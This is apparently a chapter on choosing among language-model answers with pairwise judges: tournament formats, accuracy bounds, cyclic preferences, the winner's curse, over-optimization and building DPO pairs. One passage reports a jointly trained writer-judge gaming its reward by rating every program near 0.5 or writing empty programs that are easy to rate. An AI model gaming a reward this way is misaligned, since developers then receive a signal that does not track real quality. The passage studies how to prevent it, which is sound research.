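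## Choosing one candidate by tournament

To choose among more than two candidates, a developer needs a *tournament*, a rule for which pairs the judge compares and how to combine its verdicts into one choice. At *inference*, when a finished model answers a user, the user gets the winning answer. In training, the winner or the full ranking supplies the training signal. Most of the evidence comes from inference, where a bad choice affects one answer but doesn't change the model's weights.

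### Formats and costs

In a *knockout*, or single elimination, the developer pairs the candidates at random, drops the loser of each pair and repeats until one candidate is left. In *double elimination*, a candidate is out only after losing twice.

A *round-robin* tournament compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. A *Swiss* tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates no candidates. Each round pairs candidates with similar records, so later rounds compare candidates that are hard to tell apart.

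A *rating* system can use any set of comparisons. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each candidate a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

The developer then finds the strengths that make the judge's verdicts most probable. Elo ratings express these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. After a full round-robin, the ratings rank the candidates in the same order as their win counts. The ratings are more useful than win counts when candidates have met different opponents, because a win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one.

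| Format | Comparisons for N candidates | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Swiss, log₂N rounds | (N/2) log₂N | 12 | 32 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 14–15 | 30–31 |
| Round-robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |

A rating system costs as much as the comparisons that go into it. Judging every pair in both orders doubles all these figures.

### How a knockout amplifies the judge

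Suppose a share $p$ of the candidates is right, and the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability $a$. Two right answers meet with probability $p^2$, and the winner is then certainly right. A mixed pair has probability $2p(1-p)$. After one round, the share of right answers is therefore

$$p' = p^2 + 2a\,p(1-p) = p + (2a-1)\,p(1-p)$$

Each knockout round raises the share if $a$ is above one half and lowers it if $a$ is below. Starting from 50%, a judge with $a = 0.7$ raises it to 60%, 70% and 78% over three rounds. A judge with $a = 0.4$ lowers it to 45%, 40% and 35%, so picking a candidate at random would have been better.

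The calculation is less favourable when only one candidate will do. If one of eight candidates is the best and beats each of the others with probability 0.7, it has to win three matches in a row, which happens 0.7³ of the time, or about 34%. Letting the judge vote several times on each match helps, provided that the votes are independent:

| Votes per match | Comparisons | Single best of eight wins, a = 0.7 | Winner is right, a = 0.7 | Winner is right, a = 0.4 |
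|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 34% | 78% | 35% |
| 3 | 21 | 48% | 87% | 29% |
| 5 | 35 | 59% | 92% | 24% |

In the last two columns, half of the starting candidates are right. Extra votes make the weaker judge's choice worse, because a majority of its votes is wrong even more often than a single vote.

### The knockout theorem

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout's chance of picking a right answer can come as close to 100% as a developer likes, under two conditions. The policy must have some chance $p > 0$ of answering the prompt correctly. The judge must also pick the right answer with probability at least $a > \tfrac12$ in every mixed pair for that prompt. With $N$ candidates and $K$ independent votes per match,

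$$P(\text{winner is wrong}) \le (1-p)^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil\, e^{-2K(a-1/2)^2}$$

The first term is the probability that no candidate is right. If at least one is, we can follow a right candidate through the rounds, switching to the winner whenever it meets another right one. A wrong candidate can beat it only if at least half of the $K$ votes are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of independent draws, limits the probability of this to $e^{-2K(a-1/2)^2}$. Summing this bound over the rounds gives the second term.

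A second version of the theorem keeps the number of votes fixed and adds candidates. By the formula for $p'$ above, each round multiplies $p$ by at least $1 + (a - \tfrac12)$ while $p$ is below one half. Once $p$ is above one half, each round multiplies the share of wrong answers by at most $1 - (a - \tfrac12)$, so $p$ approaches 1.

Adding candidates takes more compute than adding votes. With $p = 0.5$ and $a = 0.7$, a knockout with one vote per match needs 1,024 candidates to have more than a 99% chance of choosing a good one. With five independent votes per match, 64 candidates and 315 comparisons are enough.

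Real votes are far from independent. A judge that treats clock times as decimals will prefer candidate C to candidate B no matter how many times it votes. For that pair, $a$ is below one half and the theorem does not apply. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives an idea of how common such errors are. Its 32-billion-parameter judge, which the developers trained separately to reason before comparing two answers, was right on 80.7% of pairs with one vote and 81.7% with five. The majority of five independent votes, each with an 80.7% chance of being right, would be right about 95% of the time. In knockouts among 32 candidates, using five votes per match instead of one raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.7%.

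A judge with good average accuracy can also be worse than chance on some prompts. Suppose $a$ is 0.85 on two-thirds of prompts and 0.4 on the rest. The average is 0.7, but as the number of candidates grows, the share of prompts where the right candidate wins approaches 67%, not 100%.

Even on a single prompt, one persuasive mistake can make the formula overestimate accuracy. Suppose half the answers to the train question are right, a quarter make C's mistake and a quarter make D's. Right answers beat D's mistake 90% of the time but C's only 45% of the time, and C's beats D's 60% of the time. In the first round, the judge picks the right answer in 67.5% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. With that value of $a$, the formula predicts 75% accuracy after three rounds. Actual accuracy is 65%, because each round removes more of the answers with D's mistake, so right answers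 face C's more often. A fourth round lowers accuracy slightly.

Chen and colleagues propose a *league* for such cases. Each candidate meets several random opponents, and the league picks the one with the highest win rate, even if it has lost some matches. In the example, right answers win 59% of their comparisons against the whole mix and C's mistake wins 55%, so a large enough league would pick a right answer. But if C's mistake beat D's 90% of the time, it would have the highest win rate, at 62.5%, and a large enough league would pick it instead.

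The experiments fit the theory. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B together wrote and judged answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with four votes per match. Accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On the questions that the models sometimes answered correctly and judged more accurately than chance, it rose from 55% to 80% in fresh runs before levelling off. The league reached 53% with 16 candidates, and four or five opponents per candidate worked about as well as all 15.

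### Selecting answers at inference

SELF-JUDGE, the Llama-2-7B method that outperformed ordinary DPO in an earlier comparison, uses one model as both policy and judge. Lee and colleagues first used the same preference data to fine-tune it both to write the preferred answer and to name the better of two answers with a single token. Learning to write the answers slightly improved its judging, raising its agreement with people on new pairs from 66.5% to 68.3%.

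In the self-training stage, the policy writes two answers to each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model compares them in both orders and averages the probabilities. DPO then trains the policy on the resulting pair, without a tournament. Letting the current policy judge instead lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 44.9% to 42.4%.

At inference, the trained model writes 16 answers and judges a knockout tournament among them. This produced the AlpacaEval gains mentioned under length bias, which were 3.7 points with the verdict-only judge and 8.4 with the judge trained on principles and reasons. The second judge was also more accurate on held-out pairs (84.0% compared with 80.5%), so the formula predicts a larger gain. But GPT-4 both labeled those pairs and graded AlpacaEval, so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of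 10, the same knockouts raised the score only from 6.00 to 6.08 with the first judge and from 6.12 to 6.14 with the second.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, use a Swiss-style tournament, again with one model as writer and judge. The judge rates both answers in a pair from 1 to 10, and the gap between the two ratings determines how much the result counts:

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

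Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the ratings and $\tau$ is a small minimum weight. A candidate that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6 has a weighted win rate of 0.86 instead of 0.5. Weighting helps if the judge's ratings tend to be further apart when it picks the better candidate, but it also gives more weight to mistakes where the ratings are far apart.

The method first compares every candidate with a minimum number of opponents. It then uses the remaining comparisons on pairs with similar scores that have not yet been compared. For 16 candidates, it used at most 48 comparisons, whereas a round-robin needs 120.

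On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, switching from pointwise scoring to the tournament raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight fixes for each of 300 real software bugs, the tournament picked a working fix for 33.3% of the bugs, compared with 28.3% for pointwise scoring and 26.3% for taking the first fix.

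In Landesberg's small test with chat answers, by contrast, pairwise comparison did worse than pointwise scoring among four candidates. Comparison may work better for programs because the judge can look for the place where two of them differ. On one problem, only one of 16 programs was correct. Pointwise scoring gave it 8 out of 10 and a wrong program 10, but the correct program won all its comparisons in the tournament.

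Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing answers, rather than from how the pairs are chosen. With the same number of comparisons, GPT-OSS-20B solved 72.5% of 131 programming problems using random pairs and 76.3% using the Swiss-style method, a difference of five problems.

### Asking different questions about each pair

If repeat votes share their errors, a developer can ask the judge different questions. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) run a knockout in which votes on five prompts decide each match. One prompt asks which solution is more logical, and another asks which has fewer mistakes. The judge answers each prompt twice, with the two solutions in opposite orders. If the order changes its answer, a coin toss decides that vote.

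The table shows accuracy when the same model wrote eight candidates and judged them. "Approvals" means asking the judge to accept or reject each candidate separately on the same aspects, then picking the one with the most acceptances. HMMT is a mathematics competition, HLE is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

| Model and method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
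|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, most common answer | 88.0 | 37.6 | 8.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, approvals | 84.7 | 32.3 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, tournament | 90.0 | 38.7 | 13.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, most common answer | 53.3 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, approvals | 57.3 | 29.0 | 10.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, tournament | 64.7 | 35.5 | 11.3 | 53.3 |

The tournament came first in every column, although some of the leads are small. On HMMT, Gemini's lead over the most common answer is one problem out of 93. The tournament also takes more compute than approvals. Seven matches with five prompts and two orders take 70 judge calls that each read two solutions, while approvals take 40 calls that each read one.

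In another test, GPT-5-mini judged AIME solutions by the stronger GPT-5.2. With one general question per match, the winning solution was correct 66.7% of the time. Asking the same question five times raised this to 69.3%, while asking about five aspects raised it to 82.7%. The judge's errors were apparently much less correlated between different questions than between repeats of one.

Guan and Du also compared formats on the chess task, again with GPT-5.2's answers and GPT-5-mini as judge. The knockout chose a correct answer on 70.0% of 300 problems, the Swiss tournament on 70.3%, double elimination on 72.3% and the round-robin on 75.7%. Only 80% of the problems had a correct candidate. The knockout chose a correct answer on about 88% of those, and the round-robin did so on about 95%, with four times as many comparisons.

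### Turning a ranking into a training signal

In training, a tournament's losers matter as well as its winner. Suppose a perfect judge runs a knockout among eight candidates with a random draw. The best candidate always wins, but the second-best has a 3 in 7 chance of meeting it before the final. A developer who used an early loser as the rejected answer in a preference pair could train the policy against the second-best candidate.

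*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by seeding the tournament. The policy first writes one answer by always taking the most probable next token, and the judge compares every other candidate with this *anchor*. The results give a provisional ranking, and the knockout starts by pairing the highest-ranked candidate with the lowest-ranked, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. The final ranking depends on how far each candidate gets, with average scores breaking ties between those eliminated in the same round.

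They used rankings from five tournament formats to train Qwen3-8B to plan travel with outside tools. The judge compared each pair in both orders. Two closed models then compared the trained policies' answers to 250 requests with baseline answers, which gave the following win rates:

| Format | Comparisons for eight candidates | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
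| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 |

All five formats clearly improved the policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is the best compromise because it nearly matches the round-robin with half the computation. With only 250 requests, however, gaps of four or five points between formats could be due to chance. The seeded knockout came out slightly ahead of the round-robin on two of the five types of request, searches for nearby places (69.9% to 66.3%) and one-day trips (34.9% to 32.1%), but these leads could also be due to chance, since there were only 50 requests of each type.

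In the main comparison, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%, no better than before training. That gap is too large to be chance, but ranking may not explain all of it, because the pairwise judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge read only the final answer.

The reward for each candidate depends only on its rank, which runs from 0 for the best to $N-1$ for the worst:

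$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

These rewards become advantages as in GRPO. With eight candidates, the top one always gets about +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53. This solves the problem of tied scores, but eight equally good answers now produce as strong an update as eight very different ones. The errors largely cancel over many prompts if the order of equally good answers is random, but if the judge favours the longer ones, every such prompt pushes the policy towards longer answers.

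Other methods reduce the computation needed or the effect of random matchups. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has the judge pick winners from small groups over several rounds, repeats the tournament with new random groups and adds up each candidate's scores to get its reward. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the current best, median and worst answers as soon as the policy finishes writing it. This takes about three comparisons per candidate and avoids waiting for the slowest answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* has its separately trained judge compare candidates in a round-robin and uses the resulting Elo ratings as rewards.

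### Training the writer and the judge together

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time. The tournament does not supply the reward here. Test cases determine whether each program is right, and the model earns one reward for writing correct programs and another for rating them correctly. For a pair of programs, the judging reward is

$$r_{\text{judge}} = \frac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

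where $v_i$ is the model's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The factor $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the rating is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise.

Without that factor, the model learned to rate every program near 0.5, which reliably earned half of the reward but did not reflect quality. When the model judged pairs of wrong programs, it could also collapse into writing empty or plainly wrong programs, because these were easy to rate correctly. Singh and colleagues prevented this by having the model judge only pairs with at least one correct program.

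Both models produced eight outputs per problem. The jointly trained model wrote four programs and four judgements, while the baseline wrote eight programs. Without any selection, the joint model was still 2.7 to 2.9 points more accurate than the baseline on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points more accurate on CodeContests. It also remained more accurate when both models chose among 16 programs by the Swiss-style tournament. Training on comparisons scored higher than training on separate ratings, at 53.9% versus 47.4% on one version of LiveCodeBench. These gains do not carry over to tasks where nobody can verify the answers, because a self-judge would have no test cases to check its ratings against.

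### When preferences go in circles

All these formats work best when the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers one answer to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. If, in the train example, the judge prefers B to A because B shows its working, A to C because A is correct, and C to B because C has a neat layout, then no ranking agrees with all three verdicts.

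Suppose also that D loses to all the others. In a knockout, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins. If C meets D, for example, B beats A and then loses the final to C. With a random draw, the wrong answer therefore wins a third of the time. In a round-robin, A, B and C get two wins each and their Bradley–Terry ratings are also tied, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule.

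If the judge prefers C to B in only one of the two orders, the developer can count that comparison as a draw. B then has 2.5 points, A has 2 and C has 1.5, so B wins the round-robin. A knockout match must have a winner, and a coin toss between B and C could still send the wrong answer to the final.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such cycles occur when a separate judge compares answers by three different models. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4.0% of prompts produced a cycle when the models differed clearly in strength, and 8.5% did when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 20.9% and 22.9% regardless of which models were compared. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts form a cycle.

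Position bias is one cause of cycles. A judge that always picks the answer shown first will also produce cycles in 25% of cases if the order of each pair is random. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this, since order changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. For GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were more common where order had a larger effect. But some occurred even where all three verdicts were the same in both orders, so the judge must also have weighed different qualities in different pairs.

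The remedies had mixed effects. Averaging over both orders, rather than using a random one, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Allowing ties and asking the judge to reason step by step each led to more cycles, although reasoning reduced position bias. A checklist of criteria helped a little.

Candidates from a single policy are often close in quality, which makes cycles more likely. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that voting theorists have long known that cycles are common among nearly equal options. But the problem is not always severe. In Guan and Du's tests, between 2% and 11% of triples were non-transitive, depending on the judge and the aspect. Accuracy on GPT-5.2's AIME answers stayed between 80.7% and 84.0% when the knockout was redrawn five times, partly because most problems had several correct candidates.

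A developer who runs enough comparisons to reveal a cycle can decide how to handle it. *BlitzRank* (2026), a method for ranking documents, puts all the items in a cycle in the same tier instead of forcing an order on them. A developer who applied this to preference pairs would never pair two candidates from the same tier.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, instead rank the answers within a cycle by their number of wins and discard the verdicts that contradict this ranking. They count a verdict as a draw if it depends on the order in which the judge sees the two answers. By their measure, 67.96% of the answers that Qwen2.5-Max judged belonged to a group with non-transitive preferences. This figure can't be compared with Xu and colleagues' rates, because it counts answers instead of triples and because one win plus two draws is enough to put three answers in such a group.

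Filtering kept about 80% of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, which were used to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. With this judge, 50.5% of answers fell in non-transitive groups, compared with 64.3% for a judge trained on all the verdicts. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so filtering made the judge much more consistent but hardly more accurate.

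## What changes as the number of candidates grows

With more candidates, the judge is more likely to have at least one good answer to choose from. The set is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge greatly overrates, and that answer may get the highest score.

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a hard prompt are right, and another 2% are wrong but always earn the judge's top score, perhaps because they include a convincing false check. The judge picks a right answer whenever the candidates include at least one right answer and none of these top-scoring wrong ones. With $N$ candidates, this happens with probability $0.98^N - 0.88^N$.

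| Candidates | Set contains a right answer | Set contains a top-scoring wrong answer | Judge picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 32% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 59% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 0.6% |

Accuracy peaks at 17 candidates. A set of 256 contains about 26 right answers, but the judge almost never picks one.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports both effects in an experiment with 1,000 prompts from a set of film reviews. As $N$ rose from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the selected answers improved, but the number of unacceptable answers rated as good rose from 104 to 210.

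### The winner's curse

A judge overrates its winners even if its errors are purely random. The candidate with the highest score is usually better than average, but a lucky error has usually raised its score too. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Write a candidate's score as $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the judge's error, both measured from the average for the prompt. If $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_Q$ and $V_E$, the expected quality of a candidate with score $S$ is

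$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = hS, \qquad h = \frac{V_Q}{V_Q + V_E}$$

This is regression to the mean: only the share $h$ of a candidate's lead is real. Let $\kappa_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{winner}}] = \kappa_N\sqrt{V_Q+V_E}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = h\,\kappa_N\sqrt{V_Q+V_E}$$

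and the judge overstates the winner's lead by $(1-h)\,\kappa_N\sqrt{V_Q+V_E}$. If both variances are 1, the winner of 4 leads the average by 1.46 in score and 0.73 in quality, and the winner of 16 by 2.50 and 1.25. A noisier judge reports a larger lead for a smaller real one. With $V_E = 3$, the winner of 16 leads by 3.53 in score but only 0.88 in quality.

Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, with an extra term for errors that all candidates share. Such an error can make the scores too high or too low but cannot change which candidate wins.

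For large $N$, $\kappa_N$ grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-N selection. Each doubling of the number of candidates therefore adds less than the one before. The gain will be smaller than the formula predicts if the judge often rates candidates as tied, like the one in Landesberg's benchmark.

A developer can remove the random part of the overstatement by having the judge score the winner again and ignoring the first score. With 16 candidates and equal variances, the new score would average 1.25 instead of 2.50, because the new error played no part in the selection. Rescoring doesn't remove errors that the judge repeats every time.

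### What makes quality fall

The winner's curse makes scores too high, but it doesn't make a larger $N$ harmful, because true quality also rises with $N$ in the formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that independent normal errors alone can never make true quality fall as the score rises.

Adding candidates may fail to improve the winner if very large scoring errors are too common. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses several kinds of independent errors, assuming that true quality has an upper limit. If the errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that an extreme score is still good evidence of quality, and the winner's quality approaches the limit as $N$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, the winner's quality levels off between the average and the limit. With still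 heavier tails, such as Student's t, an extreme score eventually provides almost no evidence of quality, and the winner becomes no better than a random pick.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell for the heaviest-tailed distributions. For a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer who sees improvement up to $N = 64$ therefore cannot assume it will continue at 256.

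Normal errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. In that case, Gui and colleagues show, the winner can end up worse than a random pick. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

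$$N^\star \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{(m_r - m_w)^2}{2\,(s_w - s_r)^2}\right)$$

where $m_r$ and $m_w$ are the mean scores of right and wrong answers, and $s_r$ and $s_w$ are their standard deviations. This is only an approximate crossover point, not the best value of $N$.

The crossover point is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. If right answers score 1.5 higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 90 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 66 million, far more than a developer would sample.

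A third cause is a feature that the judge rewards beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better in a scorer's training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. Let $L$ be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, and suppose its quality is $L - L^2/2$, which peaks at one standard deviation above average. If the judge always picks the longest answer, the winner's average quality is −0.50 with one candidate, 0.25 with 4, 0.06 with 16 and about −0.50 again with 64. The selection rule is the same in each case, but larger sets tend to contain more extreme answers.

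### How often it happens

Real scorers seem to have this problem only on some tasks. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Answers scored in the top eighth were right less often than average in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a set of Python programming problems. With the reward model Starling-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than picking one at random. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen 5.9 points by 32.

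Ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs predicted these failures about as well as the study's own measure, which uses only the highest-scoring answers. None of the 13 models judged its own outputs. A model that does may perform worse, because it can give high scores to answers that contain its own misconceptions.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger spread, a pattern that makes accuracy rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. Their method uses only the scores to estimate where the fall begins, and stops sampling there. For the reward model with the most frequent declines, this improved accuracy on the affected problems and saved computation. It did not help where accuracy was still rising.

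A larger set also makes majority voting more attractive, since voting does not depend on the highest score. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge was most useful when fewer than a quarter of the candidates were correct. Otherwise, majority voting beat the judge by 4.0 points with 6 candidates and by 8.2 points with 16.

### Distance from the original model

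Researchers usually measure how strongly a method selects by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N, the standard expression is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive the divergence, let $u$ be the probability that a random answer from the model scores below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over that density. This equals $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

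The expression gives a distance of 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 4.55 for 256. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents the expression as an upper bound. The true distance can be much smaller for short answers that the model often repeats. If the winner is always an answer that the model gives half the time, the distance is at most 0.69, however large $N$ is, according to a bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

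Gao and colleagues used this distance in the first careful measurements of *over-optimization*, where selecting harder for a score lowers true quality. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then selected answers with the smaller ones. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

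which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. The models were versions of GPT-3, so the constants are of little use today.

The damage grows slowly with $N$ because distance does. If quality peaked at 256 candidates, the whole gain would disappear at about 200 million on this curve. Training can move a model much further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality when models trained directly on preference pairs, as in DPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

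The useful KL distance also depends on how many comparisons the scorer was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter. Based on their theory, they recommend letting the KL distance grow in line with $\log M$, because a larger distance risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

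### Picking from a set is harder than judging a pair

Accuracy on single pairs can make a judge look better at selection than it is. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on records of AI research agents' steps and on the agents' final reports, pairing the originals with copies that each contained one planted flaw. A judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed copy. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with flaws in reasoning, 54.5% with flaws in tool use and 47.5% with flaws in the final report.

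Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed copies at once. It fell most for the records of the agents' steps, which are long and hard to compare, and less for the final reports.

Part of this is arithmetic. If a judge succeeded on 90% of pairs and the results were independent, the original would outscore all four copies 66% of the time and all seven 48% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge scores each answer less accurately when there are more of them. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who picks from a set, especially when only one candidate is good.

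### A loop that rewrote its own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in loops where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote the instruction they worked from. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. The tasks were classifying questions and bank customers' requests, and solving school mathematics problems. For a fairer measure of accuracy, Hu and Tang used another 600 questions that the loop never used for selection.

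When the loop used 16 questions to select instructions, its final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank requests, the reported improvement with 16 questions averaged 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Using more questions also produced better instructions for question classification, but not for mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction did not improve the final result.

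These loops selected instructions, not training answers. They scored answers against known correct ones, so the errors came from testing on too few questions rather than from a poor judge. The formula also applies to training answers chosen by a judge, because it doesn't depend on the source of the noise. If a developer reports an average score of 4.8 out of 5 from the judge that chose the answers, that average is too high for the same reason.

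Testing on more questions only partly solves the problem for self-judged data. It averages out random errors, but a self-judge that treats clock times as decimals will make the same mistake however many prompts it is given. Hu and Tang also recommend scoring the first and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop has never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The equivalent for self-judged data is a *held-out check*, a test of correctness that neither the judge nor the policy has access to. A developer could apply one to a random sample of the chosen answers.

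### Errors at both ends of a preference pair

Making a preference pair from the best- and worst-scoring candidates tends to select for errors in both scores, so the chosen answer is probably overrated and the rejected one is probably underrated. In the train example, the judge might choose C for its neat working and reject A because it is terse, which would train the policy to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

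With four candidates, and equal variance in the judge's errors and the answers' true quality, the judge overrates the chosen answer by an average of 0.73 and underrates the rejected one by the same amount. The average gap between their scores is therefore 2.91, while the true gap is 1.46. With 16 candidates, the score gap is 5.00 and the true gap is 2.50. If the errors are random, labels still become more accurate as the number of candidates grows. The rejected answer is actually better in about 25% of pairs with two candidates, 11% with four and 1% with 16.

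But if the judge's error is a preference for longer answers, the pair also differs in length. Suppose length is unrelated to quality and the judge weights the two equally. With 16 candidates, the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by 2.50 standard deviations in both quality and length. The label is nearly always right, but the pair gives DPO as strong a signal to make answers longer as to make them better. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one precaution. After pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers, the developers dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

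Choosing the rejected answer at random from the losers reduces the second error. With four candidates, the judge underrates a random loser by only 0.24 on average. Evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier work in which random and worst losers gave similar results. In *West-of-N* (2024), which used such pairs to train a reward model, the worst loser gave an accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 69.5% for a random one. The gains were smaller when the model that picked the pairs was less accurate.

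Even with a perfect judge, the largest possible set of candidates would not be the best choice. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger $N$ makes each pair more clear-cut but narrows the range of comparisons. With very large sets, nearly every pair matches an excellent answer with a terrible one, so a reward model sees few examples of how to rank two middling answers. They recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers takes most of the budget.

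In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) built DPO training pairs by using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, to pick the best and worst of between 5 and 200 answers from four Llama and Mistral models. Sampling more answers brought no consistent improvement and often made the trained model worse. With 200 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better when the chosen and rejected answers scored two standard deviations above and below the average than when they were the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its length-controlled win rate rose by about three points, to 48.2%.

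Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because training on the most extreme pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best model. Errors in ArmoRM's extreme scores could also have contributed, but the researchers did not check the answers independently. Their solution was to choose the best of all the samples but reject the worst of only five. Performance then improved up to a point as they added samples.

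## Training over several rounds on self-selected targets

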